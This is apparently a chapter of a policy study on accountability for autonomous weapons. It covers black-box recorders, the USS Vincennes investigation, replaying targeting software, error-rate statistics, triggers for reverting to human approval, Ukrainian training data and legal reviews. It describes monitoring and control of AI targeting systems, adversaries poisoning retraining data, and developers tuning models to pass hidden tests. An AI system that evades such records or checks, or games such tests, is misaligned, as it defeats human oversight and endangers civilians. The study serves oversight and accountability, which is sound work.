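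## Recorders modelled on aviation black boxes

A targeting log records what people do at a headquarters, but much of an attack by an autonomous weapon happens on board after launch. The AutoPractices Project therefore suggests collecting information during use, as civil aviation does with black boxes. An in-use recorder stores data about the system and its users, either on the weapon or elsewhere, so that investigators can reconstruct events.

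### What an airliner records

Airliners carry a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder. Flight data recorders date from 1958 and store measurements such as altitude, airspeed, the position of the controls and the autopilot's settings. US rules require 88 kinds of data on airliners built since August 2002, and many modern aircraft record more than 1,000. The data recorder must keep at least the last 25 hours. The voice recorder picks up the pilots' conversation, radio calls, alarms and engine noise.

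Until recently, US rules only required cockpit voice recorders to keep the last two hours of sound. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and the recorder overwrote the cockpit conversation because nobody switched it off in time after landing. Later that year, Congress ordered an increase to 25 hours. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, issued the final rule in February 2026. The rule covers larger airliners built since 16 May 2025, and Flying's *FAA Sets New Cockpit Voice Recorder Standard* gives dates in 2027 and 2029 for other new aircraft.

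An armoured, insulated capsule protects the memory. To get a recorder certified, its manufacturer must show that the capsule survives a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100°C, and the pressure 6,000 metres under the sea. A beacon sends out sound pulses for 90 days so that search teams can find the recorder underwater.

Flight recorders are especially useful when people and software operate the same controls. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX of the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. The data recorder showed that an automatic function, triggered by a faulty sensor, had pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. Without separate records of the automatic commands and the pilots' inputs, investigators might have blamed the pilots for the dive. Despite this evidence, regulators let the aircraft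 type keep flying until a second one crashed in Ethiopia five months later, killing 157 people.

### Finding causes without assigning blame

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention contains the international rules for investigating civil air accidents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains it. Under the annex, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The country where the accident happened leads the investigation. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed or built, and where its operator is based, may send representatives. Investigators publish their findings with safety recommendations, and governments must restrict the use of cockpit recordings for purposes other than the investigation.

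These rules explain much of the recorders' value. Because the law requires recorders, an airline cannot leave them out for fear of embarrassing data. Their data formats are documented, so laboratories other than the manufacturer's can read them. The investigators do not work for the airline, and they share what they learn with everyone who flies the same type of aircraft. A weapon recorder would lack most of these benefits if military units could choose whether to fit it, only the manufacturer could decode it, and the unit under investigation read the data.

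Annex 13 does not cover military aircraft or attacks. If governments applied it literally to a mistaken strike, the country that was hit would lead the investigation and need the attacker's data. No government is likely to accept that during a war. The US armed forces' system for investigating their own accidents is a more realistic model.

### Separate safety and accident investigations

After a serious crash, the US Air Force normally holds two investigations. A safety investigation board looks for causes to help prevent another crash. It may promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use confidential statements or the board's analysis to punish anyone. An accident investigation board then takes its own testimony and writes a report for the public and the victims' families. Commanders and courts may use the evidence it collects. The safety board gives the accident board the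 factual material, including recorder data, but not the confidential statements.

The Supreme Court upheld this secrecy in 1984, in *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* The company wanted the confidential statements from an Air Force investigation into how a pilot was injured while ejecting. The court accepted that witnesses might speak less freely if their statements became public.

A force could treat weapon recordings the same way. Suppose an analyst approved a strike on a farmer's truck after four seconds. Both boards would receive the recording, but only the safety board would hear the analyst explain, in confidence, that everyone in the unit approves targets that fast because they can't clear the queue otherwise. The force could then fix the queue, and a prosecutor could still use the recording.

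Relatives of the dead may, with some reason, see the confidential half as a cover-up. In most military crashes, the victims serve in the force that investigates, so it has a strong interest in finding the cause. That interest is weaker when the victims are foreign civilians. States also have a duty to investigate war crimes and prosecute those responsible. A safety board's confidentiality should therefore never cover the recording, and a second investigation should not depend on whether the first found anything embarrassing.

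### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded what its sensors detected and which buttons the crew pressed. The Navy had the tapes hand-delivered, under a chain of custody, to one of its laboratories in Virginia. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the tapes with the crew's testimony.

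The airliner took off at 06:47 Greenwich time. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats, and because one of its guns was out of action, it was turning hard to bring the other to bear. Standing orders required American crews to label every aircraft leaving Iran "unknown assumed enemy". At about 06:50, the sailor responsible for identification reported a military IFF code that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, but the tapes contain only the airliner's civilian code for that track.

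Fogarty concluded that the military code had probably come from another aircraft, on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The sailor had selected the airliner on his console as it took off, but the device that read IFF replies did not follow the plane automatically and stayed pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds. Civilian and military aircraft shared the airport, and atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far.

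The captain, Will Rogers, told his headquarters that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. An officer in the control room said it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this. He held fire when the aircraft reached 20 miles. It did not answer repeated radio warnings. Rogers received correct altitudes until it was about 15 miles away, when the sailor who coordinated the air picture began to report that it was descending.

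| Time or event | On the ship's tapes | In the crew's reports or memories |
|---|---|---|
| About 06:50 | Civilian IFF code only | A code associated with F-14s |
| 15 miles from the ship | 11,000 feet, climbing | 7,700 feet |
| Shortly before launch | 12,000 feet, climbing, 380 knots | 7,800 feet, descending, 445 knots |
| Missile impact, 06:54:43 | 13,500 feet | 7,000 feet |

Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05, about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard of a possible threat. The airliner had not descended at any point before the missiles hit.

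Several crew members remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The tapes show that the airliner was at that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, while it was falling. This explains the memory of at least one of them, the supervisor of the ship's air controllers, who recalled the figure as the airliner's altitude in flight. A sincere witness can remember a real number but attach it to the wrong moment, and without the tapes nobody could have corrected the mistake.

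The tapes also showed that the crew were confused by the controls. One operator pressed the button requesting radar guidance for the missiles more than 20 times, but the system rejected the request because a colleague had not finished authorising it. That colleague kept pressing "engage" or "assign" when he needed to select a weapon. He pressed the correct button three seconds after Rogers had turned the key. People under fire are unlikely to remember such a sequence accurately.

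The recordings did not show why the coordinator reported a descent. Fogarty consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distorts information to fit that belief. Fogarty also considered the simpler possibilities that the coordinator had confused altitude with range on his display, or had called out ranges that others took for altitudes. The investigators had only conflicting testimony about whether the ship's intelligence team had first reported an F-14. Recordings of everything said on the internal circuits could have helped answer both questions.

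Correct data had been available throughout. Several operators' consoles showed the altitude in a small read-out, but the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. The officer advising Rogers on the air threat had a read-out directly in front of him but did not check it. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

The first official accounts repeated the crew's mistakes. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing at 400 to 475 miles an hour inside the corridor. Other evidence besides the tapes also contradicted the first account. Officials confirmed that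 two other American warships had reported the airliner level or rising, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Gulf Ships Reported Jet Not Descending*.

Even with the same tapes, senior officers disagreed about what had caused the shootdown. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the ship's data alone, but found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought that the last false report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that this one report had been decisive. The tapes established the altitude but could not show how much the false altitude influenced Rogers's decision. A second copy of the US Department of Defense report shows that the defense secretary ordered the withdrawal of an administrative censure that Crist had reported.

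The investigation was not independent. Fogarty worked on the staff of Crist, whose command was responsible for American forces in the Gulf. Crowe, who had given the public the wrong account, then reviewed the findings. In December 1988, an ICAO report placed the Vincennes inside Iranian territorial waters, and Crowe publicly acknowledged this in 1992. The American investigators asked for the airliner's flight recorder through diplomatic channels but never received it. Each side of a conflict is likely to have only part of the evidence, so an outside body that can ask both sides for data has a better chance of assembling all of it.

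### Recorders for robots and cars

Aegis recorded data because engineers needed it, not because a rule required evidence of how the crew made decisions. Roboticists have proposed recorders whose purpose is to provide evidence. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) argued that robots and autonomous systems should continuously record sensor data and their internal status. They considered such a recorder essential for finding out why a robot had caused an accident and for holding someone responsible.

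*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) proposes that the recorder also log the robot's "ethical governor", the software that does its ethical reasoning. An investigator could trace the governor's internal states just before an accident and find the step at which it went wrong. This works well when engineers have written the rules down, but a neural network that recognises rocket launchers has no written rules for an investigator to trace.

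*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft standard for robots that interact with people. It specifies one record describing the robot, one describing the contents of the memory, and a long series of operational records with dates and times. A robot can store camera images, sound, its decisions and the reasons for them, and both the movements it ordered and the movements that took place. Comparing the two helps investigators tell a bad decision from a broken motor. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot interfere with the robot. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

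An armed force would have to change several of these features. Decisions and reasons are optional fields, so a robot could meet the standard without recording what it decided or why. The checksums detect accidental damage but not deliberate changes, so a weapon recorder also needs tamper-evident entries. Overwriting would have to stop after an attack, or new recording could erase the evidence, as it did on the Alaska Airlines flight. Webb, Jirotka and colleagues treat the recorder's data as one input to a wider investigation. The Vincennes case supports that approach, because the tapes were most revealing when investigators compared them with the testimony.

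Car manufacturers have much more practical experience. An event data recorder saves a few seconds of speed, braking and steering data when a car crashes. The European Union has required one in every new car since July 2024. In December 2024, the US road safety regulator decided to lengthen the pre-crash recording specified in American standards from five seconds to 20. A violent change in speed or the firing of an airbag typically triggers these recorders. In a weapon that explodes, an impact would trigger the recorder too late, so it has to start saving data permanently when the software selects a target.

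A crash recorder may not show whether the driver or the software was driving. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, therefore requires a second kind of record in cars that can keep their lane and distance without the driver's help. It logs each time the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, is overridden by the driver or begins an emergency manoeuvre. The memory must hold at least 2,500 entries, or about six months of use.

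That record contains no video and no reasons, but it can be used to settle the question people are most likely to dispute after a crash. Weapons need a similar record, listing every change between human approval, supervised operation and no human role, including changes caused by a lost radio link. It would take up almost no storage space, and it might have shown whether the Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacked without a link to an operator.

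### What a weapon could send before impact

Suppose a loitering munition searches for rocket launchers for 30 minutes and then dives at a truck. At 5 megabits per second, its video takes up 5 × 1,800 ÷ 8 = 1,125 megabytes, of which the last minute takes up 37.5 megabytes. A cheap memory card could hold video of many such flights, but the munition destroys itself when it attacks, so the recorder has to send the most important data first.

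The following sizes are illustrative, apart from the video, and assume a link that carries 1 megabit per second:

| Data | Size | Time needed to send it |
|---|---|---|
| Status: position, mode, orders received, warnings, link quality | 2 kilobytes per second | Continuous, using under 2 percent of the link |
| Decision: chosen object, score, next most likely label, software version | 2 kilobytes | 0.02 seconds |
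| One still image of the target | 200 kilobytes | 1.6 seconds |
| Last minute of video | 37.5 megabytes | 5 minutes |
| All 30 minutes of video | 1.1 gigabytes | 2.5 hours |

A dive from 200 metres away at 50 metres per second lasts four seconds, which is long enough to send the decision and two still images, but not the video. Evidence from the last second or two will be missing even if the link works perfectly. If a child steps into view then, the final image may not show the child. A second drone filming from a distance could record what is missing, and staff need such images anyway to assess the attack.

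When an operator is already watching live video, the control station can record it. The station should also record how much of the picture arrived. The on-board software analyses the original images, but the operator may see a blurred or frozen version, so investigators need to know what images were available to each.

A commander could also forbid the munition to dive until the control station confirms that it has received the decision and one image. This delays the attack by about two seconds, which rarely matters against a parked truck, but it also allows jamming to prevent the attack. The commander could therefore require this confirmation only above a risk threshold, for example near homes, and waive it in an empty valley.

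### Replaying the input through the same software

Investigators can use the recorded images to replay the attack on a copy of the munition's software. They need the exact software version and settings, the camera's calibration, and the images as the software received them, after any cropping or resizing. If the software tracks objects between images, they also need its internal memory at the start of the sequence.

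Ordinary video may not be good enough for this, because compression discards detail and can change the result. An uncompressed colour image of 640 by 640 pixels takes up 1.2 megabytes, so at ten images per second, the five seconds before the decision take up about 61 megabytes. A drone that returns to base can easily store that much, but sending it over the link in the example takes about eight minutes. For a munition that will not return, investigators may get only the one or two images used for the final decision.

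Investigators use the first replay to check the evidence. If the munition's software scored the truck as a launcher at 93 percent and the copy also produces 93 percent, they probably have the right software and inputs. A result of 60 percent would suggest that something is missing or that the hardware was faulty. They can then change one thing at a time. If digitally erasing the pipes from the back of the truck lowers the score to 20 percent, the pipes probably caused the error. If the previous version of the software scores the original image at only 15 percent, an update probably introduced the mistake.

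Some lawyers doubt that this amounts to an explanation. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, formerly a senior lawyer in the Royal Air Force, argues that others can identify, understand and learn from human mistakes, but that with AI it may be impossible to find out what went wrong quickly enough, or at all.

The Vincennes case weakens that contrast. The investigators could question the coordinator and his colleagues, but still could not satisfactorily explain his reports. Engineers can rerun software through the same four minutes thousands of times with one detail changed, which is impossible with a person, so in that respect a recorded machine error is easier to study than a human one.

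Boothby is right, however, that a replay leaves a lot unexplained. It can show that the pipes raised the score, but not why the network treats pipes like launch tubes, or which other harmless loads it would treat the same way. The network may also respond oddly to the image with the pipes erased, because that image is artificial. Boothby also warns that a system may give correct answers in tests for the wrong reasons and later fail disastrously. Investigators should therefore replay successful attacks as well. If the score for a real launcher collapses when they erase the tyre tracks beside it, the software found the right target partly because of the tracks, and it might mistake a farmer's truck parked on soft ground for a launcher.

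Networks of programs are even harder to replay. If one drone identifies the truck, another tracks it and software elsewhere assigns the attack, replaying one program is useless without the messages it received from the others. Each recorder must store those messages, with the sender and time of arrival of each.

The AutoPractices Project maintains that in-use recording requires some form of explainable or interpretable AI, so that the record covers the system's reasoning at the time and afterwards. This requirement is too strict, because replays and records of the operating mode are already useful with software that nobody can fully explain. A force that waits for explainable networks before it starts recording will lose the evidence from every attack in the meantime.

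### Explosions, jamming and capture

An airliner's recorder has to survive a crash, but not a warhead exploding next to it. It weighs about 4 to 5 kilograms, more than a whole Switchblade 300 loitering munition. An armoured recorder therefore makes sense mainly for larger drones, vehicles and ships that are meant to return. Many American F/A-18 fighters carry a recorder that separates from the aircraft in a crash and floats, but a cheap munition weighing a few kilograms has no room for a similar device.

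The AutoPractices Project points out that a black box could be a network connection that continually updates a remote store, rather than a physical device. Civil aviation has moved in this direction. After Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 disappeared in 2014, ICAO required new designs of large airliners to make recorder data available quickly, which can be done by transmitting it.

Weapons cannot send records to remote storage when jamming cuts their link, which is also when they are most likely to act alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a force carries out 100 attacks. The link works in 80 of them, and 2 of those hit the wrong target. The enemy jams the link in the other 20, and 2 of those also hit the wrong target. The remote store then covers 80 percent of the attacks but only half of the mistakes. The error rate calculated from the stored records would be 2.5 percent, while the true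 rate is 4 percent overall and 10 percent under jamming.

A force can recover some of the missing records. The munition can save its data and send them in a short burst if the link returns, or pass them to a nearby drone that flies back to base. Radio bursts may reveal the sender's position to the enemy, which matters more for the relaying drone than for a munition about to explode. A fibre-optic cable avoids jamming where the range allows it. For the remaining attacks, the force should at least record where and when the weapon lost contact, and inspect what it hit.

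The enemy may also find a recorder in a munition that failed to explode. Encryption can protect the recordings if the munition carries only the key that encrypts them and the key that decrypts them stays at home. This does not protect the recognition software, which has to be readable on board to work. Automatic erasure would protect more, but it would destroy the evidence after a crash on friendly ground. A small munition could reasonably erase its software and keep the encrypted recordings.

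### Recording what people saw and heard

The AutoPractices Project also calls for recorders to capture events from the viewpoint of the people involved, not just technical data. For a supervisor, that would mean recording the screen, the headset audio and every input. This would show whether a warning appeared, but not whether the supervisor noticed it. An eye-tracking camera could show whether the supervisor looked at the warning, although people can look straight at something without taking it in.

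Audio can help explain why a crew attacked the wrong target, as cockpit video from Iraq shows. On 28 March 2003, two American A-10 attack aircraft fired on a British convoy near Basra and killed a soldier, Matty Hull. The vehicles carried orange panels to mark them as friendly. On the recording, a controller assures the pilots that no friendly forces are in the area, and they then notice the orange and persuade themselves that it belongs to rockets. Position data alone would have shown where the pilots fired, but not that they had seen the panels and mistaken them for rockets.

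The United States at first refused to let the British coroner use the video in court. It agreed only after The Sun, a British newspaper, published it in February 2007, almost four years after Hull's death. Foreign victims can expect more difficulty than this court, which belonged to a close ally.

Air Data News' *FAA mandates 25-hour cockpit voice recorders on new aircraft* reports that pilot unions worried about privacy, access to the recordings and whether crews would still talk freely. The FAA replied that existing protections limit the recordings' use to safety investigations, but acknowledged concerns about what happens to them after they are returned to aircraft operators. Soldiers have more at stake, because a recording could support a court martial or a war crimes trial. Crews that talk less are also less safe, since one person's doubt only helps if the others hear it. Commanders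 should therefore not be able to use the audio for routine appraisals, and investigators should be able to open it only after an incident or a credible report of civilian harm.

The AutoPractices Project recommends black boxes for AI systems but gives no example of an armed force that has required or fielded one. Forces already have some of the parts, including combat systems like Aegis that record sensor data and console inputs, aircraft recorders, and control stations that can save a drone's video. Ships, control stations and reusable drones are the obvious places to start because their recorders usually survive the attack. The cheapest addition would be to save the software version, the original images and the operator's screen together, with synchronized timestamps.

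## Using data from operations to change systems and thresholds

When records reveal that a system is making mistakes, somebody has to decide whether to keep using it, restrict it, retrain its software or withdraw it. The AutoPractices Project wants a panel of military, legal, political and technical experts to decide, after comparing the results with the risk thresholds set earlier. But a panel takes time to meet, and the system may attack again tomorrow. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, therefore expects commanders in the field to act first. With a few gaps filled in, the two proposals combine into this sequence:

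1. *The crew and the recorder* save what the software received and did.
2. *Analysts* establish what the weapon hit and whom it harmed.
3. *The unit* reports errors to neighbouring units and to headquarters.
4. *The commander* restricts or suspends the system.
5. *Engineers and testers* look for the cause and retrain the software if necessary.
6. *The panel* decides whether forces should go on using the system, pause it, update it or discontinue it.
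7. *Testers and lawyers* check any new version before units receive it.

Kwik illustrates the third and fourth steps with an imaginary drone whose software misreads a pattern on local clothing from a certain angle. As a result, the drone kills several civilians during a month-long operation. Each platoon knows of one mistake and could easily dismiss it as an accident. The problem only becomes visible when platoons compare reports. Their commanders can then act even if they don't know the cause. One might stop using the drone, another might launch it only after surveillance has found no local civilians, and a third might use it only for defence where no civilians are present.

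Kwik considers all three responses reasonable. He would object to a commander who guessed that the clothing caused the errors and launched the drone whenever nobody in view was wearing it. The reports show only that the drone misidentifies local civilians, so the restriction should cover the widest plausible explanation until engineers find the cause.

Kwik's framework is only a recommendation. He points out that commanders who don't know of a risk lack the state of mind needed for criminal liability. That gives a commander wary of liability a reason not to ask what the drone hit, so a force that wants the framework to work should make its checks and reports compulsory.

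### Tiny AI lifecycles

The AutoPractices Project expects some AI systems to go through "tiny AI lifecycles" at the point of use, in which a unit collects new data, retrains the model on them and puts it back into service. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, two US Army officers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describe a scenario from a 2025 symposium in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and the autonomous weapons sent to attack no longer recognise them. A unit in this position may need to update its weapons within hours.

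Retraining on pictures of tanks with tyres might solve the problem. But a neural network uses many of the same learned numbers for every object, so changing them to recognise one object can alter its response to others. The new version might mistake a lorry loaded with tyres for a tank, even if the old version reliably ignored such lorries, and tests of the old version cannot rule this out. The enemy also controls part of what the unit films, and could put tyres on farm vehicles to corrupt the next round of training.

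Retraining can also make an existing threshold unsuitable. Suppose that 95 percent of objects scoring 90 or more were lawful targets before retraining, but only 80 percent are afterwards. If the commander leaves the threshold for attack at 90, the share of attacks directed at unlawful targets rises from 5 to 20 percent.

A force can avoid such surprises by freezing the model, but the model will then fall behind as the enemy adapts. Freezing would not have helped with Kwik's drone, because the fault was in its software from the start.

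### How many error-free uses are enough

Suppose that a system makes n attacks and analysts find no mistakes. Its true error rate, p, may still be above zero, because a system that rarely errs will often get through a series of attacks without a mistake. If the attacks are independent, the chance of that is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians take as the 95 percent upper bound the error rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

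(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Thirty error-free attacks therefore support only a claim that the error rate is below about 10 percent. It takes about 300 to support a claim of a rate below 1 percent, and about 3,000 for 0.1 percent. If analysts find one mistake, the force needs 473 attacks to support the 1 percent claim, and if they find two, it needs 628.

The attacks also have to be independent. Three hundred attacks in one valley during one dry week mostly test the same conditions, and 300 images of the same truck provide little more evidence than one use.

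The formula assumes that analysts notice every mistake. If they notice only a share s, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (n × s). After 300 attacks in which analysts noticed no mistakes, the upper bound on the mistake rate is 2 percent if they miss half of all mistakes, and 5 percent if they miss four in five.

After an update, the count of attacks used to estimate a weapon's error rate may have to start again. Repairing the radio does not affect target recognition, but retraining the recognition network changes it, and the size of the change to the network does not show how much its behaviour has changed. Suppose a force makes ten attacks a week and retrains every two weeks. Each version is then used in only 20 attacks, and even 20 attacks without an error support only the conclusion that the error rate is below about 14 percent. A force that updates this often cannot establish that its weapon is accurate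 from combat results alone.

Moving the weapon from open country to a town may also restart the count, even if the software stays the same. Under the US directive on autonomy in weapons, as Kwik quotes it, a variant of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that they fall outside the earlier approval.

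### The targets a system passed over

Forces learn what happened to the targets they attacked, but seldom learn about what they passed over. This selective feedback distorts both estimated error rates and retraining.

Suppose a drone surveys 1,000 trucks, of which 20 are rocket launchers. It attacks 15 trucks, 12 of them launchers and 3 farm trucks. Careful analysts will find that 80 percent of the attacks were correct, but they will not learn that the drone missed 8 of the 20 launchers, because nobody checked the other 985 trucks.

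Less careful analysts may record only that all 15 trucks burned, and report 15 successes. Engineers who retrain the software on these results will train it to identify the three farm trucks as launchers, and the next version will probably attack similar trucks with more confidence. Kwik, drawing on research by Hathaway and Khan, reports that most assessments after American strikes focus on whether the attack achieved its military aim, such as whether the target needs another strike, and rarely account for civilian harm.

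Selective feedback also makes it riskier to lower a threshold than to raise it. If a drone attacks only objects scoring 90 or more, the force can work out from past attacks what would have happened with a threshold of 95, but it has no results for objects that scored 85. Analysts can provide this information by examining a random sample of the objects the drone passed over. A sample of 300 from the 985 trucks would contain two or three missed launchers on average.

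Casualty thresholds need the same kind of correction. If staff predicted 40 civilian deaths across 100 attacks and investigators later find 90, the estimates were too low by a factor of 2.25. A commander with a cut-off value of 5 predicted deaths per attack has in effect been approving attacks that kill up to about 11 civilians. Correcting this requires raising the estimates or lowering the cut-off value.

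### A trigger for returning to human approval

A force can decide in advance how many errors an autonomous weapon can make before a person has to approve each of its attacks. This requirement lasts until testers clear the weapon. Setting the number beforehand matters because a commander during an offensive will find reasons to treat each error as an exception.

Suppose the force tolerates an error rate of 1 percent and wants to detect a rise to 5 percent. It counts wrong attacks over 100 uses:

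| Wrong attacks that trigger the change | Chance of a needless change at a true rate of 1 percent | Chance of catching a true rate of 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| One | 63 percent | 99 percent |
| Two | 26 percent | 96 percent |
| Three | 8 percent | 88 percent |

An engineer monitoring a factory might set the trigger at three errors, to avoid needless stoppages. With a weapon, waiting for the third error means accepting three wrong attacks, whereas a needless change slows the force somewhat and takes up some of its operators' time. That favours a trigger of one or two errors, at least near civilians.

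The trigger also depends on how soon results arrive. If the force makes 20 attacks a day and analysts take five days to assess each one, 100 more attacks will go ahead before they find the error that should have stopped them. At an error rate of 5 percent, about five of those attacks will be wrong. Faster assessment may therefore protect more people than a lower trigger.

Staff can also count warnings that come before anyone is hurt, such as attacks that a supervisor vetoed or errors that engineers find when they replay recordings. Counting these would trigger the change sooner. Where jamming or the speed of the threat makes human approval impossible, the trigger should lead to tighter limits on use or to withdrawal.

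Resuming autonomous attacks should require more evidence than suspending them. While people approve each attack, the software still proposes targets, and analysts can check its proposals without anyone acting on the wrong ones. About 300 varied proposals without an error would support an error rate below 1 percent. The analysts should work separately from the operators who approve attacks, because a hurried operator's approval is poor evidence that a proposal was correct.

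### Combat video from Ukraine

Ukraine has opened more combat data to weapon developers than any other country is known to have done. In December 2024, the founder of OCHI, a non-profit system that gathers video from more than 15,000 Ukrainian drone crews, told Reuters that it had collected two million hours of video since 2022 (RNZ, 2024). *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Ukraine opened a portal that offers allies more than two million hours of video, with over five terabytes added every day.

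The two totals are suspiciously similar, and the 2026 figure may repeat the older one. At 5 megabits per second, five terabytes hold about 2,200 hours of video, so an archive growing by five terabytes a day would gain about 800,000 hours a year.

Developers mostly need labelled images, which are much scarcer than raw video. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* describes Avengers Labs, a platform that the defence ministry opened to Ukrainian companies in August 2026. The platform holds five million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones, mostly from Delta, Ukraine's battle-management system. Some reports, including UNIAN's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*, misreport these frames as five million videos. At 25 frames per second, five million frames make only about 56 hours of video.

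About 30 Ukrainian companies use the platform, and up to 12 British ones are due to join. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukraine anonymises the data, releases it after a delay and does not let the British companies download it. The delay protects soldiers, but it also means developers train on the enemy's earlier disguises.

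Little is public about how anyone verifies the results. The ministry claims that software trained on this data analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month and detects about 70 percent of enemy targets. Calculating that rate requires counting the targets the software missed, and the announcement does not explain how this was done. The rate also does not measure how often the software flags something harmless. Euromaidan Press describes checks on companies, but these cover their links with Russia, not the accuracy of their models.

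UNIAN, relaying The New York Times, reports that developers judge a model by its false detections and misses in a closed computing environment. Once it performs well, they can load it into a drone's fire-control computer, where a soldier can pick "tanks" from a menu. The head of one company claimed a false-signal rate below 5 percent in training, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, but it is unclear what that rate measures. If the software flags 5 percent of harmless objects and only 1 object in 50 is a target, more than 70 percent of its alarms would be wrong.

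Most AI drones still require a pilot to confirm the target, which limits the damage from false alarms. But Russia and Ukraine have used small numbers of fully autonomous attack drones, and a former Ukrainian defence minister has set up a fund to bring one to the battlefield in 2027. Selective feedback is likely to be a problem for these weapons because the footage comes from places where crews expected to find the enemy, and an attack drone's own video ends on impact.

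### Legal review of weapons that keep learning

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. It covers the study, development, acquisition and adoption of a weapon, but does not mention learning after adoption. To review a weapon that learns in use, lawyers would have to foresee everything it might encounter and what it might learn as a result. This is probably impossible except for very tightly limited systems.

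Many lawyers therefore propose further reviews after deployment. The main objection is that Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful use, but if a weapon learns something in May and is reviewed in June, it has already acted on what it learned. One answer is for each review to cover the weapon's present behaviour and anything it could reasonably be expected to learn before the next review. Engineers then have to limit how much the weapon can learn between reviews, with tighter limits where what it might learn carries greater legal risk.

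Some lawyers also distinguish between optimising a behaviour and modifying it. A weapon that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving vehicle does the same task more efficiently, and may need no new review if the danger to civilians does not increase. If it learns to attack closer to civilians than the original reviewers assumed, it needs a new review. The distinction is sensible but does not reduce testing much, because somebody has to test the weapon to find out which kind of change has occurred. Even aiming ahead could be dangerous if the weapon learned to fire before it had a clear view of the road.

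If each of 500 drones learns from its own flights, the force soon has 500 slightly different weapons to review. If the force instead pooled the data and sent every drone the same tested update, it would have only one version to review.

Kwik wants reviews to be provisional, to continue after deployment, and to take in new data without waiting for complaints. Most existing rules require a new review when the weapon or its use changes. Kwik's main addition is to require one also when people's knowledge of the weapon changes, as with the drone that had always misread the clothing. He accepts that this goes beyond present law and would strain states with few resources.

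### Fast updates against slow tests

A slow review can cost lives, because tanks covered in tyres keep firing while lawyers at headquarters consider the update for them. Under US Army rules, a weapon's legal opinion becomes invalid if soldiers substantially change the weapon's intended use or expected effects, and a central office must issue a new one. McKee and Colclough call this office a single point of failure that cannot keep pace with innovation at the front. They suggest letting unit lawyers carry out preliminary reviews, letting regional commands approve modifications to a weapon that headquarters has already reviewed, or creating a board that fast-tracks urgent cases.

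Regional approval looks the most promising, because headquarters could define in advance which changes the regional command may approve. The risk is that the lawyer who reviews the update would work for the commander who wants it. All three proposals would speed up the legal opinion, but the lawyers would still need test results to base it on.

Engineers can do some of that testing overnight by running a new version on recordings of 3,000 different harmless vehicles. If it raises no false alarm, its false-alarm rate on vehicles like those is probably below 0.1 percent. The force would have to keep the library of recordings up to date and hide it from the people who train the model, who could otherwise tune the model to pass. Even a good library cannot show how the model will perform in a town or season that nobody has filmed.

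A commander who cannot wait for the tests to finish can use the new version to suggest targets while a person approves each attack. The force can then use the update within hours, and testers get the checked suggestions they need. This requires more operators and a working radio link. If the link is jammed, the old version will miss tanks with tyres on them, and the new one may attack lorries carrying tyres. Far from civilians, a commander might reasonably risk using the new version. On a road that civilians use, the old version's mistakes are less dangerous to them, and the force should rely on weapons that a person aims until the tests are complete.

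## What states require during use, and where they disagree

Armed forces keep logs, count errors or go back to requiring human approval only if someone with authority over them insists on it. The United States has probably published the most detailed rules on autonomous weapons of any major military power, but even these are much stricter about which weapons can be fielded than about what happens in each attack.

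### Directive 3000.09

The main American text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Operators must have displays they can easily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

Testing and training must also give sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander intended. If the weapon can't stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. Suppose a brigade sends a loitering munition to search an empty valley between 06:00 and 07:00, and at 06:40 a strong wind pushes it outside the search area. The munition may request an operator's input,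 but if jamming has cut the radio link, it must break off the attack.

This rule requires the weapon to do what the commander intended, whether or not that was sensible. A munition that stays over a busy road for six hours complies if the commander intended it to.

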